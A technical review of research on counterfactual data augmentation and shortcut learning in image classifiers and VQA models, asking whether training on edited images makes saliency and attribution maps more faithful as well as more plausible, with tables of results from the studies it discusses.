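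The evidence from VQA is weaker. Teney and colleagues had records of where people looked for about 7% of the training questions. For these questions, they hid the regions people had looked at and set the target for every answer to zero. Adding gradient supervision to training on these edits raised VQA-CP accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. The gain came from yes-or-no questions, and they warn that a model can score above 62% on these by always giving the same answer. They therefore also trained a simpler model without yes-or-no and number questions. The edits raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0%, but adding gradient supervision lowered it to 44.7%. When they instead hid everything except the regions people had looked at, accuracy was 40.6% with the edits alone and 38.3% with gradient supervision added. They did not try random pairs on VQA or measure the quality of explanations.

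### Training on the wrong regions

Two other methods, HINT and SCR, had raised VQA-CP accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Like the saliency penalties for image classifiers, they act on the model's gradients rather than editing images, and train the gradients to be larger in regions that people consider important. Their inventors credited the gains to better visual grounding, meaning that the model bases its answers on the relevant parts of the image. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this explanation by training models with each method on the wrong regions.

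| Regions used in training | HINT, accuracy on VQA-CP | SCR, accuracy on VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between models trained on relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. The models trained on relevant regions also got mostly the same questions right and wrong as the others, with about 90% agreement.

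Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by regularisation, that is, by stopping the model from fitting its training data too closely. The model then relies less on how often each answer occurred in training, which helps on VQA-CP because those frequencies differ between the training and test sets. Consistent with this, accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76% on the training set, and from 64.4% to about 60% on ordinary VQA data. Better grounding should not have lowered either figure.

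They then tried a loss that needs no regions and pushes the score of every answer towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on VQA-CP, about the same as HINT and SCR.

HINT made the maps slightly more plausible. The rank correlation between the model's gradients and human importance scores was 0.01 for UpDn, 0.05 to 0.06 after training on random regions, and 0.10 after training on relevant ones. The increase from random to relevant regions came with no gain in accuracy. Even after training on relevant regions, the region with the largest gradient was not among the three most relevant for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

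Shrestha and colleagues did not test edited images, but their result casts doubt on the CSS gains. Many of the images with hidden objects have a target of zero for every answer, and training on them closely resembles using the loss that worked without regions. CSS also helped most on yes-or-no questions, as did HINT and SCR with random regions. The obvious control would have been to hide random objects. CSS became less accurate when its candidates included less relevant objects, which is some evidence that the choice of objects matters.

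Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the usual tests are unfair to grounding methods. The object features a VQA model receives often lack the information needed to answer the question, so directing the model to the right region can't help. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods were much more effective. This suggests that grounding can help when the features contain the needed information, but it does not change the explanation for the original gains.

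### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness separately

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined training on edited inputs with direct supervision of gradients. Their method adds four terms to the usual loss. Two of them use edits:

- With only the important regions visible, the model should still give the correct answer.
- With the important regions hidden, it should give every answer the same probability.

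The other two terms penalise gradients on unimportant regions and reward agreement between the gradients and human importance scores.

On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact object masks, VisFIS raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% when the answer frequencies changed. With random regions in place of the important ones, accuracy was only 33.3%. On two datasets of real photographs, VisFIS raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and these gains also disappeared with random regions. VisFIS therefore passed the control that HINT and SCR failed. It also raised accuracy slightly when the answer frequencies stayed the same.

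Ying and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Chang and colleagues' method that used a gradient penalty and shuffled the features in unimportant regions. On one of the photographic datasets, it lowered accuracy under changed frequencies from 28.8% to 18.0%. Shuffling may explain the drop, because it was also by far the worst way to replace features in VisFIS.

Plausibility was measured by the rank correlation between a map and human importance scores. Faithfulness was measured by how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when parts of the image are hidden. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall little when only the regions it marks are visible, and a lot when they are hidden.

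They then compared these scores with accuracy on 4 million individual predictions. When the explanation was faithful, accuracy rose with plausibility, from about 12.5% for highly implausible explanations to about 90% for highly plausible ones. When the explanation was unfaithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This fits the four cases in the first section. Ying and colleagues caution that the relationship need not be causal.

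The effect of training on the explanations is less encouraging. In the table, plausibility is the correlation multiplied by 100, and the last two columns show drops in confidence, in percentage points.

| Training on CLEVR-XAI | Accuracy, changed frequencies | Plausibility | Fall, only marked regions visible (lower is better) | Fall, marked regions hidden (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
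| Ordinary | 36.8% | 28.8 | 34.7 | 47.6 |
| Random regions hidden, same answer | 39.1% | 17.3 | −5.3 | 22.5 |
| Unimportant regions hidden, same answer | 40.9% | 16.3 | −6.7 | 26.5 |
| Both kinds of edit | 41.5% | 23.4 | −5.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradients matched to human scores | 41.6% | 37.2 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| VisFIS, all four terms | 43.8% | 22.7 | −0.3 | 29.5 |

VisFIS was the most accurate, but its maps agreed with people less than the ordinary model's did. Models that did better on one faithfulness score usually did worse on the other, and Ying and colleagues conclude that supervision generally doesn't make explanations more faithful. They name one exception, the model trained on both kinds of edit, which is important because its training is the closest of the six to counterfactual data augmentation.

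It is doubtful that the explanations themselves improved. The faithfulness scores are computed by hiding regions in the same way as the training edits. Hiding random regions during training improved the first score by 40 points, although it gave the model no information about which regions were important, so most of that improvement must come from the model getting used to hidden regions. Adding the edits that hide important regions raised the second score from 26.5 to 37.2. But these edits train the model to lose confidence when important regions are hidden, so the score could rise without the maps becoming better at identifying what the model uses.

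Ying and colleagues also tested whether plausibility and faithfulness scores, or measures of how a model responds to hidden regions, help predict its accuracy when answer frequencies change. Across models, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under changed frequencies, and adding the other measures did not improve the prediction.

### Models that write out their reasons

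More recent work uses vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder and can write out their reasoning before they answer. Some can also zoom in on part of the image while reasoning. A user will naturally take the enlarged crop as the evidence for the answer, so the crop serves as an explanation and may be unfaithful.

Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a model's answers depend on its visual reasoning steps. In *From Illusion to Intention* (2025), a model trained only to give correct answers stopped producing visual reasoning steps but still answered 87.6% of questions correctly.

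Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced each crop with a different part of the image, left the written reasoning unchanged, and had the model answer again. For two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, accuracy hardly changed. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training, which rewarded these models for using crops but not for choosing useful ones.

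The result shows that the answer did not depend much on the crop. The model could still have used the image, because the full image was available and the written reasoning may already have contained what the model had read from the original crop. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues reward crops that are small but sufficient for another model to answer the question. This makes the crops more informative but does not necessarily make the model use them.

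Some researchers train models on counterfactual images without testing explanations. *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (2025) reports better visual reasoning after training on generated sets of images and captions that differ in controlled ways. CLIP only scores how well an image and a caption match, so it produces no written explanations to check.

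In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify the image regions that contain the evidence for each question, write out its reasoning and then answer. The training set of about 100,000 images includes three versions of each example. In the original, the model should identify the right regions and give the correct answer. With the evidence masked, it should answer "unknown". With irrelevant regions masked, it should answer as it did for the original, which keeps it from learning to answer "unknown" whenever it detects a mask. Training penalizes the model for guessing when the evidence is masked, and the penalty is larger if the guess is correct, because the model must then have relied on something other than the evidence.

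They compared the result with DeepEyes and GRIT, another model that names regions, on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence.

| Test | DeepEyes | GRIT | DeFacto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "unknown" with the evidence masked | 33.1% | 46.1% | 64.1% |
| Answers "unknown" with a different image | 40.3% | 46.3% | 61.4% |
| Gives the correct answer but names the wrong region | 11.0% | 11.6% | 5.6% |

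The first two results are too weak to confirm Xu and colleagues' claim that the model's correct answers depend on visual evidence. DeFacto was trained to answer "unknown" on masked images, which gave it an advantage in the first test. The second test was less like its training, and DeFacto still gave an answer other than "unknown" to almost 40% of the questions, even though the image was the wrong one.

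It is also unclear how much the edited images contributed. Accuracy on the 1,500 questions was 60.8% with the full method and 56.8% without the rewards for handling masked evidence. The full method also scored higher on finding the right regions and answering correctly, with 35.5 compared with 20.9. But the version without those rewards also lacked the reward for naming the right regions, which could account for much of the difference in that score.

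None of these tests shows that the model uses the regions it outputs as evidence. The third test compares those regions with human annotations, so it measures plausibility. In the first, Xu and colleagues masked the evidence that people had marked, not the regions the model had output. To test faithfulness, one could mask the model's regions and compare the effect with that of masking other regions of the same size.

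## Direct measurements of explanation faithfulness

Deletion and insertion scores test an attribution map by removing or restoring the marked regions in steps. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a filling such as black, then the next highest, until nothing of the picture is left. Insertion starts from the filling and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define both scores as averages:

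$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi\bigl(x_{-\text{top }q}\bigr), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi\bigl(x_{-\text{bottom }q}\bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's confidence in its original answer, and $Q$ is a list of fractions, such as 10%, 30% and 50%. In the image $x_{-\text{top }q}$, filling replaces the fraction $q$ of pixels that the map ranks highest. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

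Both scores are valid only if confidence falls because evidence was removed, not because a half-black photograph disrupts the network's predictions. They also work best when each region affects the prediction on its own. If a network can recognise a duck from either its bill or its feet, removing the bill alone doesn't lower confidence, so a map that correctly ranks the bill first gets no credit.

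### Comparing two networks

Deletion scores are safest for comparing several maps of one network, but a study of augmentation has to compare maps of two networks, and the scores can then mislead. Suppose network A has a confidence of 0.9 in "waterbird" on the full photograph, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as successive quarters of the picture are removed. The area under this curve is 0.30. Network B has learned to classify images with missing regions and gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an area of 0.55. The higher area makes B's map look much less faithful than A's, but it may be just as faithful, because B's confidence is less sensitive to missing regions.

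Removing the quarters in random order helps to separate the quality of the map from the network's response to removal. If A's confidence runs 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.325, and A's map improves on random order by only 0.025. If B's runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the area is 0.70, and B's map improves on random order by 0.15, which makes it the better map on this comparison.

Even a deletion score's margin over chance depends partly on the network. A network that relies on a small watermark loses confidence as soon as the watermark is deleted, while one that relies on a whole bird loses it gradually. Perfectly faithful maps of the two networks would therefore get different deletion scores. Augmentation that shifted a network's reliance from the watermark to the bird could make the score worse without making the map less faithful.

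### Inputs that a network has never seen

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much of the change in a network's predictions comes from the fill that replaces removed pixels. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. With half of each image removed, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image missing, its new predictions were already largely unrelated to the photograph's content.

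This bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, a method that hides regions of an image at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. They removed the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: ResNet-50's own, one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four. When they ran LIME with eight different colours filling the hidden regions, its top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random regions would.

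After ResNet-50 was retrained on images with a random half of the patches blacked out, removing the regions marked by the network's own map changed its answers faster than removing those marked by the other three maps.

Edited training images could raise measured faithfulness mainly by resembling the images used in deletion tests. The copies that Chang and colleagues made also contain filled regions, so deletion-test images are less likely to be unfamiliar to a network trained on them. Part of any gain could be real for a method such as LIME, which hides regions to make its maps and so benefits when the network responds sensibly to hidden regions. But, as with the random regions in the VisFIS experiments, the gain would not depend on whether the edits broke a spurious correlation.

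Vision transformers can help separate the two effects because researchers can drop image patches instead of painting over them. In the same test, the transformer's own map clearly beat the other three without retraining, and retraining on incomplete images made little difference. If counterfactual augmentation improved a transformer's scores on this test, familiarity with the filling would be a less likely explanation.

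### Retraining before the test

The remove and retrain (ROAR) test, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, also avoids unfamiliar inputs. It removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that those pixels were important.

ROAR assumes that any information a retrained network can do without was unimportant to the original network. This assumption fails when a shortcut and a core feature both predict the label. Suppose a network classifies birds entirely by the lakes behind them, and its saliency map correctly marks the lakes. A network retrained on pictures with the lakes removed can learn to recognise the birds instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label, for example if it is the outline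 of a duck.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that ROAR evaluates many explanations at once and cannot assess a single explanation of a particular model. They prefer to train the model itself on incomplete inputs before explaining it. They worked with text, but their experiment is one of the few to apply the same faithfulness tests to models trained with and without edited copies of the training examples.

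The argument for this training starts from a simple case. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The model has never had to classify that symbol, so its answer, and therefore the measured importance, depends on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. But readers expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

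Hase and colleagues doubled every training batch by adding a copy of each text with 50% to 95% of its words masked at random and its label unchanged. They trained ten BERT models this way on each of six datasets and compared them with ten ordinary ones. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average. In a separate check, accuracy on incomplete texts was up to 22.9 points higher than after ordinary training.

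They measured the same two drops in confidence as Ying and colleagues, calling them sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness is the drop when the marked words are removed (higher is better). The table gives results in percentage points for SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last row is for a search that tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best score.

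| Explanation | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, with masked copies | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, with masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Integrated Gradients improved on both measures, while LIME and the search got worse on both. The drops were sometimes larger on other datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the comprehensiveness of a random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6.

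Hase and colleagues do not take the lower scores to mean worse explanations, because strange inputs easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1, which lets a search find words that seem decisive when they are not. Comparing each method with the search supports their caution. LIME's sufficiency became 7 points worse on SNLI, but its distance from the best explanation the search found shrank from about 22 points to 13. For comprehensiveness, the same distance grew from about 6 points to 11. Whether LIME became more faithful therefore depends on the measure and on whether it is judged by its raw score or by its distance from the best explanation found.

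Because the masks were random, this experiment tests the effect of familiarity with missing words, not the effect of removing a shortcut. It still shows that adding label-preserving copies can change faithfulness scores by 10 points or more, in either direction, while the explanation method stays the same.

### High scores through other features

A network can also recover its confidence through features it did not use on the full image. Zhang and McMillan showed this by optimising maps directly for the insertion score. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, these maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM.

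They then checked which internal features produced the score. For each photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, each time choosing the channel that most supported the original answer, until the network's confidence halved. With these channels off, the optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, while maps from established methods such as Grad-CAM kept 38% to 46%. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect. The same kind of optimisation also made the network predict a requested class from an all-black input in 97% of cases.

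Blocking changes that moved the internal activations away from their original values lowered the share to 42%, and the insertion score was still 0.590. The method has no threshold for when the share is too large, as its inventors acknowledge. On the vision transformer they tested, a version that removed image patches instead of channels did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two established methods.

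Grad-CAM doesn't optimise its maps for insertion, so this result is not a direct objection to it. But training on edited images could produce a similar problem even without such optimisation. Suppose a network is trained on photographs of ducks on lakes and on copies in which grey replaces the lake. It might learn to use the bird when the surroundings are grey and the water otherwise. If its confidence is 0.9 when only the bird is visible on grey, a map that marks the bird gets a high insertion score. But the network still uses the water in the complete photograph, and only a realistic edit, such as replacing the lake with a forest, would reveal this by changing its answer.

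### Maps of planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting a shortcut and measuring reliance on it separately from the map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then tested reliance by adding the same signal to new images and counting how often the network's prediction switched to that class. They compared networks that switched in more than 85% of cases with clean networks that switched in fewer than 10%.

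The maps distinguished poorly between the two kinds of network. The table gives each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. All the test images contained the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, clean network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
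| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, input gradients marked the tag slightly more clearly for networks that did not rely on it than for those that did. No method reliably revealed the background blur, even in networks that depended on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3, and people who saw only the predictions gave 4. Telling participants about possible shortcuts did not change either median. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, knew about the shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept named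 in advance.

The clean networks in this experiment had no training incentive to learn anything about the tag. Augmentation usually puts the shortcut in every class, which is closer to one of the conditions in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). That paper revisited a well-known 2019 result, in which layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, to find out whether such maps highlight a watermark because the network uses it or because it stands out.

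The experiment used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs to make three training sets. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appeared on half of each, and the third set had no watermarks. Networks trained on the confounded set had an AUC of 0.92 on similarly confounded images but 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had learned to rely on the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced set scored 0.89 on both.

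All three kinds of network gave the watermarked area about twice as much attribution per pixel as the image average, and networks trained without watermarks gave it the most. When the test image had no watermark, the same area received about the average. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the attribution method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% to 3%.

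A simple edge-detection filter with no access to any network gave similar results. Clark and colleagues also reversed the brightness encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks. Accuracy was about the same, but two of the five methods now gave watermarked areas less attribution instead of more. For at least those two methods, attribution depended on how the pixels were encoded as numbers.

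The balanced set is what perfect augmentation would produce, so this experiment comes close to comparing maps before and after augmentation. A map could change very little even though the network had largely stopped relying on the watermark.

However, some attribution to the watermark may be legitimate, because a network may have to process a translucent mark to recognise the animal behind it. Clark and colleagues discuss this possibility. The share of 2% to 3% may also understate the effect of training, because it appears to include test images without a watermark, for which the networks' maps hardly differed. Although the difference was small, all five methods attributed more to the watermark after confounded training than after balanced training.

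Such small differences can carry information that people don't notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human viewer with a classifier. Using simple computer-generated shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their heat maps, using 70 networks of each kind. On maps from the remaining networks, it was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

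The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because the classifier could use any systematic difference between the maps, including one in the wrong part of the image. The classifier also needed many networks whose reliance was already known, which someone checking a single retrained network would not have.

### Tracing a shortcut to the training images

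An experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives a more favourable result for a different kind of map, which marks regions of the training images that influenced an answer instead of regions of the test image. Bacha and George compute how the network's parameters would change to reduce the loss on a training image and, separately, on a test image, then compare the directions of the two changes. Opposite directions mean that learning from the training image would harm the answer on the test image. The gradient of this comparison with respect to the training pixels gives the map.

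Small networks were trained to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured square in the corner of some dog pictures. The share of dog pictures with the square took 17 values from 0% to 100%. The networks' reliance on the square was tested by adding it to pictures of ships. As the share rose, the networks classified more of these ships as dogs, and a growing part of the strongest attribution in the most harmful training images fell on the square.

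Here attribution rose with measured reliance, as it should if the maps are faithful. But the evidence is thin because there were only five test images at each level. Part of the rise may also have a simpler explanation. When more dog pictures contain the square, more of the harmful training images will contain it too, and a conspicuous square may attract attribution whether or not the network uses it. A study could test this by measuring attribution only on training images that contain the square, and by including a version of the set in which the square appears equally often in all classes.

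In a separate example, a network had learned to recognise sheep by a red square and misclassified a sheep without one as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in the test image. The square was missing from that image, so a map of it could hardly have shown the cause of the error, but the map of an influential training image did highlight the square. A fair test of an ordinary attribution map requires the shortcut to be visible in the test image.

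### Maps before and after a change in training

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps from models trained in several ways, including one that used edited images. In one experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia and the shortcut was the X-ray view. In the training set, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had X-rays from one view, and the test set reversed this pattern.

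One network trained only on images whose pixels outside the diseased area had been shuffled, an edit that preserves the label. Another, ActDiff, trained on complete images and was penalised if its internal representation differed from that of the shuffled version. GradMask penalised large gradients outside the diseased area, much as Chang and colleagues' saliency penalty did. Mask overlap here is the area the map and the expert's outline share, divided by the area they cover together.

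| Training | AUC, correlation reversed | Mask overlap, input gradient | Mask overlap, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The network trained only on images with shuffled surroundings generalised better than the ordinary one, but its results varied widely between runs. When view and disease were unrelated, it scored only 0.50, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training. ActDiff raised AUC the most, but its overlap fell on both kinds of map. GradMask had the highest overlap with input gradients but performed no better than chance. Chang and colleagues later found a similar mismatch on Waterbirds.

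A synthetic task gives a clearer example of a map that did not match the network's behaviour. The network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two, and a small box in a corner was a perfect shortcut during training. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. A network trained normally used only the box, so its test AUC was 0. Another network, trained on images with everything outside the crosses shuffled, learned the real task, but its average Integrated Gradients map still marked the box.

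Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned from the crosses also respond to similar shapes elsewhere. If so, the map may correctly show that the box affects the output, even if the effect is too small to change the answer. But the map may also be wrong. Moving the box and measuring the change in output would show which is the case. Their broader conclusion, that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation, holds either way.

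Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, studied blur, colour shifts and changes in daylight. A network trained on clear photographs produced distorted Grad-CAM maps when the pictures were blurred. In one example, the map for the label "fish" marked the man holding the fish. Fine-tuning on blurred pictures is known to improve accuracy, but it left the maps distorted.

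As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues train the network to reproduce, for a blurred picture, the map that an ordinary network gives for the clear one. They call the resulting maps more faithful, but they define faithfulness as agreement with the clear picture's map. When the fish is too blurred to recognise, the network may use the man instead, and a map that marks him would then be accurate. Training the network to mark the fish would make that map more plausible but less faithful. The fine-tuning result still shows that a network can train on altered images without its maps returning to the regions that people expect.

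### A decisive experiment

These studies do not settle how counterfactual augmentation affects faithfulness. Hase and colleagues compared faithfulness scores across two kinds of training, but did not include a shortcut. Although Clark and colleagues varied the shortcut, they did not test the maps against each network's measured reliance on it in individual images. A better experiment would combine the two designs, using one attribution method and the same settings throughout.

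The test images could show a duck or a sparrow, each on a lake or in a forest. With these four versions, the Shapley rule from the first section can measure how much a network relies on the bird and on the background. Suppose that before augmentation the network's confidence in "waterbird" is 0.95 for the duck on the lake, 0.35 for the duck in the forest, 0.85 for the sparrow on the lake and 0.15 for the sparrow in the forest. Replacing the forest with the lake adds 0.60 for the duck and 0.70 for the sparrow, an average of 0.65. Replacing the sparrow with the duck adds 0.10 on the lake and 0.20 in the forest, an average of 0.15. The lake accounts for 81% of the 0.80 difference between the duck on the lake and the sparrow in the forest. If the explanation map gives the lake 60% of the attribution, it is off by 21 points.

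After augmentation, the four values might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05, which puts the lake's share at 11%. If the map now gives the lake 40%, it has moved towards the bird and become more plausible, but it has also become less faithful because it is off by 29 percentage points.

The average error alone would not be enough to judge faithfulness. A map that gave the lake 15% for every network would be off by 66 points before augmentation and by only 4 afterwards, even though it contains no information about the network. The experiment therefore needs networks trained with several strengths of the spurious correlation, so that researchers can check whether the share the map gives the lake rises and falls with the measured share. An edge filter, like the one Clark and colleagues used, would show how well a map can do without access to the network.

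Matched controls would separate the effect of breaking the correlation from other effects of edited images:

- One group of networks would train on the originals and copies with a background from the other class.
- A control group would get equally many copies from the same editing tool, but with a different background from the same class, which leaves the correlation intact.
- Another control group would get copies with random regions filled in, as in Jain and colleagues' retraining.

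Each group would need several training runs, because maps and accuracy vary with the random initialization. The test images should come from a different editing tool than the training images, or from computer-generated scenes in which bird and background can change independently, so that no group benefits from having learned the editing tool's artifacts. The study could report deletion and insertion scores alongside the main result, with random rankings for comparison.

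If the maps tracked reliance better only in the group with backgrounds from the other class, the likely cause would be breaking the correlation. If they improved equally in the group with backgrounds from the same class, the cause would more likely be training on edited images. If the measured reliance changed but the error stayed the same, augmentation would have changed the classifier without making its explanations more faithful.

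## Stress tests of edited training data

The experiment just described has one shortcut and assumes that the editing tool changes only the background. Real photographs often contain several shortcuts, and editing tools make mistakes.

### Several shortcuts at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, asked whether removing one shortcut makes a network rely more on another. Their UrbanCars dataset has 8,000 training images, each with a car in the center, a second object on the right and a scene behind them. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background matches the car in 95% of the training images (an alley for a sedan, for example). The second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, independently matches the car in 95%, so neither matches in only 0.25% of the images.

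Li and colleagues report how far accuracy drops when one or both shortcuts mismatch. The table converts these gaps into accuracies.

| Training | Images like the training set | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | 96.8% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 77.4% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
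| Subsampling by second object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Chang and colleagues' edits covered the car with a grey box or replaced everything outside the car's bounding box with noise. The edits closed the accuracy gap for mismatched objects but widened the background gap from 15.3 to 16.0 points. Li and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the background, but the accuracies suggest otherwise. On mismatched backgrounds, the ordinary network did well only when the second object matched the car. Its accuracy on these backgrounds, averaged over matching and mismatched objects, was about 55%, compared with 79% for the network trained with the edits.

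Subsampling is a clearer case of one shortcut replacing another. It discards images until the second object no longer predicts the label, and it lowered the same average to about 32%. But only about 800 images remained, so the network may also have had too few cars to learn from. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes patches from one image into another, lowered the average to about 31%.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses a linear model to explain how the accuracy gap associated with a shortcut can widen without the classifier relying on it more. Each feature adds its strength to the score if it agrees with the label and subtracts it otherwise, and a positive score is a correct classification. Suppose the strengths are 2.2 for the bird, 2.9 for the background and 2.2 for a watermark. A duck on land with the usual watermark scores 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.5. If edits to the training data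 randomise the watermark, its strength falls to zero and the same duck is misclassified with a score of −0.7, although the background's strength is still 2.9. The worst case, a duck whose background and watermark both disagree with the label, improves from −2.9 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, editing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower accuracy in other groups.

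An attribution map whose scores add up to 100% could be misleading here, because the background's share rises from 40% to 57% even though its contribution is unchanged. A reliance test would correctly show no change. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes suitable pairs of test images for UrbanCars that differ only in the background or only in the second object and need no inpainting.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background that matched the label in 95% of training images and a watermark that matched it in 90%. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was mismatched. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was mismatched. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised,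 and 98.2% with both randomised. These results are for a ResNet-50, but accuracy changed in the same directions in CLIP's vision transformer. *MiMu* (2025), which trains transformers to resist both kinds of shortcut, leaves their interaction as an open question.

A reliance test can also miss shortcuts when the data contain several. Alavi trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Randomising one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the network's score detected all eight.

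### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they put a translucent watermark on every validation image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labelled a goldfish "carton". Saliency maps had highlighted the watermark on cartons, but Clark and colleagues found that maps can highlight a watermark even when the network doesn't rely on it. The overlay test is therefore better evidence of the shortcut.

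They then retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds. Before this retraining, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After retraining with either kind of edit, it raised accuracy by 36 points. This is weak evidence that the model relied more on the watermark, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so six points is three images. The watermark's effect on overall accuracy hardly changed, from a drop of 25.4 points to 25.9 with texture edits and 25.0 with background edits.

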